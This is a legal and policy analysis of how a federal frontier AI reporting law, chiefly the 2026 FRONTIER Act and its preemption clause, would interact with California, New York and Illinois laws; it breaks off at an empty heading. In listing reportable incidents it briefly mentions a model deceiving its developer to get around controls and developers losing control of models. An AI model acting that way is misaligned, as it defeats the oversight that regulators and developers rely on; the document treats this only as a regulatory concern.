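# Ceiling or floor: how a federal frontier AI reporting law should treat state laws

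## What preemption is, and who already makes frontier AI developers report

A frontier AI reporting law requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, report on new models and notify a government when something goes seriously wrong. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Congress is considering a federal law and has to decide what would happen to the state laws if it passed one. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Under ceiling preemption, Congress sets a rule that states may not exceed. Under floor preemption, it sets a minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force.

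Reporting deadlines show the difference between a ceiling and a floor. A discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026 would give a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws. Suppose Congress enacts the 15-day rule, and on March 1 a developer discovers an incident that both federal and New York law cover. Under a ceiling, New York's deadline no longer applies. The developer must report to a federal office by March 16, and New York officials learn of the incident only if the developer or the federal government tells them. Under a floor, New York's deadline still applies, so the developer must report to New York by March 4 and to the federal office by March 16,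 and can send both reports together. A floor would not protect a state's 30-day deadline, because that is weaker than the federal one. The draft shortens its own deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so its deadline is longer than New York's and Illinois's only for other incidents.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can displace state law explicitly in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose, either because federal law occupies a whole field or because state law conflicts with it. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) describe these categories in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy.

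Small differences in the wording of an express preemption clause have large effects on which state laws it displaces. Clauses that displace state laws "related to" a subject reach widely. The Supreme Court held that the one in the Airline Deregulation Act displaced state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. The railroad safety statute has a narrower clause, which lets states regulate until the federal government issues a rule "covering the subject matter". The Court read it to bar claims that a train had gone too fast, because federal rules already set speed limits, but allowed claims about inadequate warning devices at the same crossing.

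Another common formula bars state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court held that a clause of this kind displaced California's slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could obey both sets of rules. Such a clause would very likely displace a state's 72-hour reporting deadline if the federal deadline were 15 days. But the Court has also held that two such clauses allow state requirements that match the federal ones in substance, and that a state may attach its own remedies, such as damages, to a matching duty. So a state under this kind of ceiling could probably copy the federal deadline into its own law and enforce it, unless Congress barred that.

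The choice of noun in a preemption clause also affects what the clause blocks. Adkins and colleagues report that "requirements" ordinarily includes duties under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. In a boat safety case, by contrast, the Court read "a law or regulation" to mean only enacted rules, so the clause did not block injury suits. A ceiling on state reporting "requirements" might therefore also block a lawsuit claiming that a developer should have warned the public of a danger, even if Congress never considered lawsuits.

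Congress can set a ceiling for some state rules and a floor for others in the same statute, as it did in the federal pesticide law. States may regulate the sale and use of pesticides more strictly than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does, but they may not impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The labeling clause decided *Monsanto v. Durnell*, as the law professor Michael Herz explains in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for two decades when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned of a cancer risk. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer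 Warnings*). The EPA had approved a label with no cancer warning, so a state-law duty to add one was a labeling requirement different from the federal ones.

Justice Jackson, in dissent, saw no difference between the federal and Missouri requirements, since both demanded an adequate warning. In her view, the EPA's approval was only a judgment, possibly a mistaken one, that the label met that standard. The majority treated the approved label itself as the legal requirement. The same disagreement could arise over AI safety plans. If a federal office approved a developer's plan, a state demand for more would resemble Durnell's demand for a cancer warning. If the office merely received the plan, the developer would have a weaker argument that the federal government had settled the plan's content.

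### When the statute has no clause on the point

Field preemption has the broadest effect, because it displaces even state laws that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a state crime to break a federal rule on carrying alien registration papers. The state law added no new duty, but Congress had reserved the field for the federal government, so the state could not enforce the rule with its own penalties. Courts do not often find field preemption. Adkins and colleagues stress that a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself, since Congress often writes detailed rules without meaning to exclude the states. A federal statute on AI reporting would therefore not displace state laws just because it was detailed.

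Conflict preemption applies to particular state laws and comes in two forms. The simpler one is impossibility, where no one can comply with both the federal and the state law. The Court's illustration is a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8 percent. Different report deadlines do not make compliance impossible, because a developer that reports within 72 hours has also reported within 15 days. Impossibility could arise if, for example, a federal rule required a developer to keep an incident confidential and a state required it to publish the same facts.

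The other form is obstacle preemption, where a company can obey both laws but the state law interferes with what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, so that airbags would spread gradually. The Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out a driver's airbag, because a state duty to install one would have taken away that choice. The federal rule worked as a ceiling even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the claim. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a similar claim over rear seatbelts. The federal rule again gave carmakers a choice, but preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the regulation.

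Both cases bear on the 72-hour example if Congress stays silent on preemption. A developer would argue that Congress chose 15 days deliberately, perhaps to let companies investigate before they report, and that a three-day rule upsets that balance. A state would answer that Congress wanted prompt reports and had no particular reason for choosing 15 days. Either could win, and the outcome would depend on evidence of Congress's purpose, which might be limited.

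The current justices also disagree about obstacle preemption itself. Justice Thomas has long rejected it because he thinks courts should not strike down state laws for conflicting with purposes that Congress never enacted, and Justice Gorsuch has joined him. Their side won in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor*, an implied preemption case against a military contractor. Thomas wrote for six justices, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026) describes the three dissenters as favoring broader preemption and cautions against assuming that conservative judges as a group do. The same post suggested that Monsanto might struggle to get five votes in *Durnell*, but Monsanto got seven, including four from the *Hencely* majority.

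The most likely reason for the shift is that *Durnell* involved an express preemption clause and *Hencely* did not. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that if Congress wants a ceiling, it would be unwise to rely on courts to infer one.

### Savings clauses, and how courts read express clauses

A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. Some savings clauses provide that nothing in the statute preempts a given class of state laws. Others preserve state law except where it is "inconsistent" with the federal statute, and a few define that word. Under the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, for instance, a state law is not inconsistent if it gives consumers greater protection, so the federal statute sets a floor.

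A general statement that state law survives may fail to protect a particular state law. The auto safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause under which meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court relied on that clause to read the express preemption provision narrowly, but still found the claim preempted because it obstructed federal aims. Congress can reduce this risk by providing that a stricter state duty, such as an earlier deadline, does not conflict with the federal one.

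When a clause is ambiguous, courts have traditionally applied a presumption against preemption. They assume that federal law does not displace the states' historic powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has called this presumption a cornerstone of its preemption law, but it has just as often decided cases without mentioning it.

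The Supreme Court went further in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), which concerned a Puerto Rican statute that let the island's public utilities restructure their debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code expressly bars states from creating such schemes, and the Court held that Puerto Rico counted as a state for that purpose. Because the Code contained an express preemption clause, Justice Thomas wrote for the Court, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption". He relied instead on the clause's plain wording.

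Lower courts disagree about how far that sentence reaches. By Adkins and colleagues' count, four federal appeals courts had dropped the presumption for express clauses by 2023, while the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision*, a law-firm commentary that takes the manufacturers' side, treats *Durnell* as further proof that the presumption is gone. Herz, in The Regulatory Review, reads the decision as resting on one provision of one statute and warns against drawing larger lessons about federalism from it. His caution seems right for preemption in general, but *Franklin* is plain enough about express clauses that a state defending its AI law should not count on the presumption to override clear wording. If the wording is unclear, whether the presumption applies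 may depend on which court hears the case.

### What developers have to report

Frontier AI laws and bills define the companies they cover mainly by computing power. In the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that grew out of the June draft, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The state laws apply the same measure to models. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which in the June draft are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

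A reporting duty, in the sense used here, is any legal duty on such a developer to publish or file information about its models, its safety practices or incidents. The duties differ in who receives the information and when:

- **Published safety plans.** A large developer writes and posts a "frontier AI framework". The plan sets out the level of risk at which the company will act, its measures against that risk, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and who inside the company decides on use and release. In the June draft, the company reviews the plan at least once a year and publishes any material change within 30 days.
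- **Reports on new models.** Before or at release, the developer publishes a transparency report with the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and the part that outside evaluators played. A substantially modified model needs a new report.
- **Incident reports.** The developer notifies a government office after a critical safety incident. The June draft makes this channel confidential and adds another for catastrophic risks that arise when a developer uses its own models internally, before any customer has them.
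- **Periodic filings.** New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current information about their ownership and business on file with state agencies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft has no equivalent.

Audits are closely related to these duties. An outside auditor examines the developer's records and reports on whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is adequate. The June draft would require an audit within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

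Governments want this information because the potential harms are large and the developer holds nearly all of it. Only the company knows what its pre-release tests found, or that an intruder copied its weights, until it chooses to disclose this. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

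Each kind of report has a different use. A published plan lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with what it said it would do, and a model report shows customers and researchers what the developer tested. An incident report is most useful when it arrives early enough for officials to warn other companies or limit the damage, which is why states care about the deadline. An agency uses ownership filings to identify whom it is regulating and where to send a legal notice.

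Without mandatory reports, officials depend on goodwill and personal contacts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. The caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what caused an incident.

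### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires safety frameworks and model reports, requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act follows the California pattern but adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires ownership filings. A repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

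Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. It has the same deadline, filings and maximum penalty as New York's law, and also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

The resemblance is close enough that the Future of Privacy Forum described the June draft as bringing much of the state framework into federal law. A federal statute modeled on these laws would overlap with them on almost every duty, and its preemption clause would determine whether the state provisions that differ remain in force.

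### What Washington has done so far

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to use a budget bill to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Supporters cut the period to five years in search of a compromise, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Some of the resistance came from Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, who argued that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. She has since sponsored a bill that pairs preemption with federal rules. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how senators would vote on a ceiling that came with federal reporting duties.

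President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stayed in force.

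The order also called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for one. Under it, Congress would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and keep states out of areas "better suited to the Federal Government". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with their zoning powers and control over how their own agencies use AI. The White House also opposes creating any new federal body with broad power to regulate AI. Earlier that month, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers had written to Trump objecting to his administration's interference in state AI legislation, so the division over preemption is not strictly partisan.

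At the start of December 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers to report. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the bills split off from the June draft had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that by November 29 one of the act's two authors was rewriting its preemption clause as a floor and had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues still listed it as a work in progress on December 1. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary arrangement by executive order under which some developers show the government their models before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment.

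## The preemption clauses in the 2026 federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed three versions of a preemption clause for frontier AI since June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the first two together. In June they proposed barring a broad class of state laws for three years. In July they narrowed the class and dropped the time limit. In November Trahan, without Obernolte, announced a version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

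### The June draft

Section 121 of the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that states would keep their laws of general applicability and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment. Because the clause divides regulation by stage, a state could regulate how a hospital uses a chatbot but not how the developer trains the underlying model.

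Reporting duties fit that division badly. A safety plan covers decisions about both training and release, and a developer may not discover an incident caused by training until after release. The sponsors' explanations suggest they meant the clause to cover such duties anyway. A summary from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte titles section 121 "Federalization of State Laws Regulating AI Model Development". According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), a question-and-answer document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized". The document also listed California's AB 2013 as displaced. That law requires developers to post summaries of their training data and is not about catastrophic risk, so the June clause reached well beyond frontier safety.

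By "federalize", the sponsors meant replacing a state law with a federal duty that states could help enforce. In the same document, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said that state attorneys general could opt in to receive the developers' nonpublic information and would share enforcement with the US Attorney General, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Broadband Breakfast reported that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with its freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

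The draft met opposition within two weeks. On June 16, a group of 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that the tech industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law.

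The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department, and introduced the result on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. By their account, the new clause preempts state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework itself addresses. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but now calls the bill "the best proposal (so far)". *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, attributes the change to the narrower preemption. The July clause would preempt less state law than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress acted again.

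### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of every lower tier. The money thresholds apply to the combined total for a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Which companies | Duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
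| Large frontier developer | Those that also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; registration, including the names of major owners |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

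The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can cross the threshold by further training an existing model. The spending test is new since the June draft, whose revenue test alone would have missed a heavily funded company with modest sales.

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. To meet the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations.

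Most of this information would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The bill shortens the June draft's deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out;
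- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

Each violation of the reporting duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order would last 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only by making a new finding.

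State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue for the same federal penalties. Their suits would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. This opt-in is the main thing the bill offers states in return for giving up their own reporting laws. However, states opt in "pursuant to the regulations" that the Under Secretary issues, and the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" issue rules on the procedure. An Under Secretary who disliked state involvement could delay the rules, and states would then have to argue that they could opt in without them.

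### What section 9 bars

Under Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, no state or local government may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of the three covered subject areas the bill defines.

Frontier AI risk transparency covers a developer's disclosures, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risks, what its tests for them found, or what a model's characteristics and training mean for those risks. Third-party auditing covers outside review of the same matters. It includes any state requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain a certificate, registration or approval before training or releasing a model. Incident reporting covers a developer's reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and about other events relevant to a model's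 potential for catastrophic harm.

All three areas concern information about safety and outside checks on it, and none plainly includes a rule about safety itself. Suppose a state forbade developers to release a model without a specified safeguard against bioweapons misuse. Section 9 would not expressly bar that rule, because the rule requires no disclosure, audit or report, but the state could not require developers to report on their compliance. A developer would have to argue that the rule obstructed the federal scheme. The power to suspend models would help that argument only a little, because the bill makes it the exclusive route for federal officials without mentioning states. It would be strange for Congress to displace state reporting duties but leave states free to impose heavier safety duties, and the sponsors may not have intended this.

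California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, because the covered areas concern disclosure and reporting "by a developer", and an employee who goes to the authorities is not the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provisions, although the June draft had some.

### What counts as a "new" obligation

The effect of section 9 on the existing state laws depends largely on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it means imposed after the Act passed, states could keep enforcing their existing duties but could not add more. California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws, and the other 47 states could not copy them. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, whatever the date of the state law, all three statutes would lose any reporting, audit or transparency duty that went beyond the Act.

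The everyday meaning of the word favors the first reading. The verb "enforce" suggests the other, since a state that may not adopt a later law will rarely have one to enforce. That is not conclusive, because Congress might want to stop a state from enforcing a law it passed in defiance of the Act. Section 9 also sets no date for deciding whether an obligation is new, an odd omission if the clause is meant to freeze state law at a particular moment.

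The sponsors' explanation of the clause is clearer than its text. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. The three legislatures had already passed those laws, so a clause limited to future laws would not preempt any of them. It would also leave developers under several reporting regimes, although the sponsors gave greater uniformity as one reason for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

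"Additional" therefore seems the better reading of "new". But Congress would vote on the bill, not the summary, and judges who put the text first may give little weight to a document from one member's office. A state could also invoke the presumption against preemption in courts that still apply it to express clauses. The sponsors could remove the doubt by replacing "new" with "additional", or by adding that the bar applies to laws already in force.

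The word "substantive" creates a smaller difficulty. A state that only attached its own penalty to a breach of the federal duty would arguably be adding a remedy, not an obligation. A developer would reply that the Act already lets state attorneys general sue, subject to notice to the US Attorney General and priority for federal suits, and that a separate state penalty would bypass those limits. A duty to send a state office a copy of the federal incident report is probably both new and substantive, though it looks minor, because the Act requires the developer to report to the Under Secretary, not to the state.

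The choice of reading matters more because Section 9 has no delayed start and would apply from enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The verifiers' assessments would start later still, up to a year after the first licensed verifier was ready to work. If "new" means additional, states could not enforce their incident-reporting duties during the first months, when developers would have no federal channel to report through.

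The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has criticized this gap and the lack of an expiry date. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Congress could meet that request by making each part of section 9 take effect only when the matching federal duty does.

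### The four savings provisions

Section 9 lists four kinds of state law that it does not affect. The broadest is generally applicable law that does not target AI developers, such as the law of fraud or negligence, so a person injured by a model could still sue its developer in state court. But the provision begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9, not the rest of the Act. A developer could still argue, as Honda did successfully in *Geier*, that a particular injury claim obstructed Congress's objectives. Section 5 separately makes licensed verifiers immune from state-law suits over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed. Victims of such harm can sue a verifier only under federal law, and only for death or serious injury that the verifier caused by willful misconduct.

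States may also regulate how deployers and users employ AI systems, provided they impose no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". This distinction is hard to apply to the largest developers because they deploy their own models. The bill defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others, which most people would call releasing it. A state rule about how a developer offers its own chatbot to the public could therefore count as a permitted rule on deployment or an unprotected rule on release. Even an unprotected rule would be preempted only if it fell within the three areas covered by section 9. A requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines, for example, would stand either way because it is not about catastrophic risk or incidents.

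The bill more firmly preserves state laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, with no exception for duties on developers. Its examples of such laws include rules on sexually explicit content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls. The last provision preserves state rules on which AI systems state governments buy and how they use them. A state could probably obtain some of the information it could no longer demand by law, for instance by buying models only from companies that share their test results. The provision refers to "State governments", so it is less clear that a city could do the same.

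### Developers below the federal threshold

Federal duties under the FRONTIER Act begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects every "artificial intelligence developer", regardless of how much computing it uses. The term covers any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model for its own use or for others, unless it is solely a deployer. A university laboratory or a startup with a small medical model would qualify. On its face, the bill shields these developers from state reporting rules but imposes no federal duties on them.

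The definition of "catastrophic risk" near the start of the bill may close much of this gap. It covers only harm from a *frontier developer's* handling of a *frontier model*, so a smaller model cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the bill, however dangerous it is. The transparency and auditing areas cover only matters related to catastrophic risks. Read literally, they therefore do not reach state rules about smaller models, leaving states free to regulate those models.

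A developer below the threshold would answer that this reading gives the broad definition of "artificial intelligence developer" almost no effect. The drafters could have used the narrower term "frontier developer" in section 9 but did not, and they wrote "an AI model" rather than "a frontier model" throughout the covered areas. Courts usually follow a statute's own definitions, and the sponsors describe the clause as limited to what the federal framework addresses, so the literal reading is probably stronger. But the outcome is uncertain enough that a small developer facing a state disclosure law would have good reason to sue.

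The definition protects states less on incident reporting, because that area begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to catastrophic risks. Suppose a state required the maker of a diagnostic model to tell the health department whenever the model gave patients dangerous advice. The wording of section 9 would cover that rule, although the bill contains no similar federal duty. The savings provision for general laws would protect a single reporting rule for all medical products, but not a rule written only for AI. ARI has similarly warned that courts may apply the clause to laws about AI safety problems for patients and consumers.

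The mismatch could also grow, because the Under Secretary may raise the computing and money thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. Yet the bill tells the Under Secretary to set them to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, since they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If smaller models became dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the federal duties, and whether states could act in the meantime would depend on how the courts read section 9.

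### Trahan's November floor

On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that calls for "floor preemption". The bill would leave more protective state laws in force and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues, summarizing Politico, write that the new version would preempt only "less stringent" state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

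The two descriptions of the floor differ on state laws that are exactly as strict as the federal one. Such a law would survive if the bill preempted only less stringent laws, but might not if the bill saved only more protective ones. The difference could decide what happens to New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines if the new version keeps the July bill's 72 hours. Much will depend on the wording of the full text, which Trahan has not yet released.

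### Four state rules under the July and November versions

**California's incident reports.** SB 53's duty to report incidents to the state falls within section 9's incident-reporting area, and no savings provision applies because SB 53 targets AI developers. Under the July text, California could enforce the duty only if "new" means later in time. If "new" means additional, as the sponsors' summary implies, the duty would lapse and California would have to rely on opting in to the federal reports. Even if the federal law set only a floor, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, which is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours. The state might keep the rest of the duty, including the right to receive reports directly, if the final text compared individual provisions and counted a second recipient as extra protection.

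**A risk-disclosure duty on a smaller developer.** Suppose a state requires a company that trained its largest model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, to publish its assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company has no duties under the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text, the state would probably win on the literal definition of catastrophic risk, but the company could point to the breadth of "artificial intelligence developer". If that argument succeeded, a duty the state enacted after the federal law would be preempted under either meaning of "new". The state's position is much stronger under the November floor, because almost any state duty would be more protective than the absence of a federal one.

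The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to announce training runs in advance. Large developers must register before they develop a frontier model, but they register their identity, owners and contacts, not their plans. If a state required advance notice to monitor catastrophic risk, its rule would fall within the transparency area, which includes information about a model's training when the disclosure relates to such risk. A state that passed the rule after the Act could not enforce it under either reading of "new". If the state required the same notice to plan for electricity demand, the July text would probably allow it, because the disclosure would not relate to catastrophic risk. The outcome could therefore depend on the purpose lawmakers wrote into the state statute, and a court would have to consider whether an energy rationale was genuine. If the federal law were a floor, the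 state would argue that a duty with no federal counterpart is more protective by definition. That is a natural reading of Trahan's proposal, but the text would need to confirm it.

*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have required large developers to publish a child-protection plan for chatbots that have a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. The July text would not preempt that requirement, because the plan does not concern catastrophic risk and the savings provision for minors protects it even though the duty falls on developers. The floor should not change that result, since none of the federal duties concerns children. The Utah bill would also have required public safety plans, and incident reports within 15 days, from developers above 10^26 operations. The July text would preempt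 those duties because they fall in the areas that section 9 closes to states.

### Prospects after the November elections

H.R. 9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

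Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. Their House majority makes a ceiling like the July text less likely to pass that chamber. Politico reported that Trahan may advance her proposed floor without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Trahan's bill also has rivals within her own party. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably build on the party's own AI framework and not necessarily on her bipartisan deal. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Representative Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They may no longer hold that view, because the move to a floor answers the main Democratic objection. It is also unclear which committee would take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming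 speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Democrats have promised oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and hearings on this could build support for a reporting law, whichever bill contains it.

The Senate and the president are harder obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, and Democrats are well short of that in both.

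Trump has consistently favored a ceiling. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A floor would keep the most demanding of the state laws that the White House's March framework asked Congress to displace. The White House could also object to the proposed Under Secretary, although the office would have narrower powers than the broad AI regulator that the framework opposed.

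The administration has also opposed state frontier bills directly. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law already preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

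Jung argued in June, while Republicans still held both chambers, that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. The election reversed the parties' positions, but a compromise is still necessary. To enact a floor, Democrats need votes from some Republican senators and, in practice, Trump's signature. Republicans need Democratic votes in both chambers to enact a ceiling. A deal might combine a ceiling on a short list of duties with stronger federal rules, or a floor with limits on what states may add.

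State legislatures will not wait for Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before the election, and that Utah's Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of section 9.

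## The case for a federal ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling agree with Fiefia that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter, but they also want states to stop imposing reporting duties about those risks once Congress acts. They disagree about how much state law Congress should displace and how strong the federal duties should be.

### Who supports a ceiling, and on what terms

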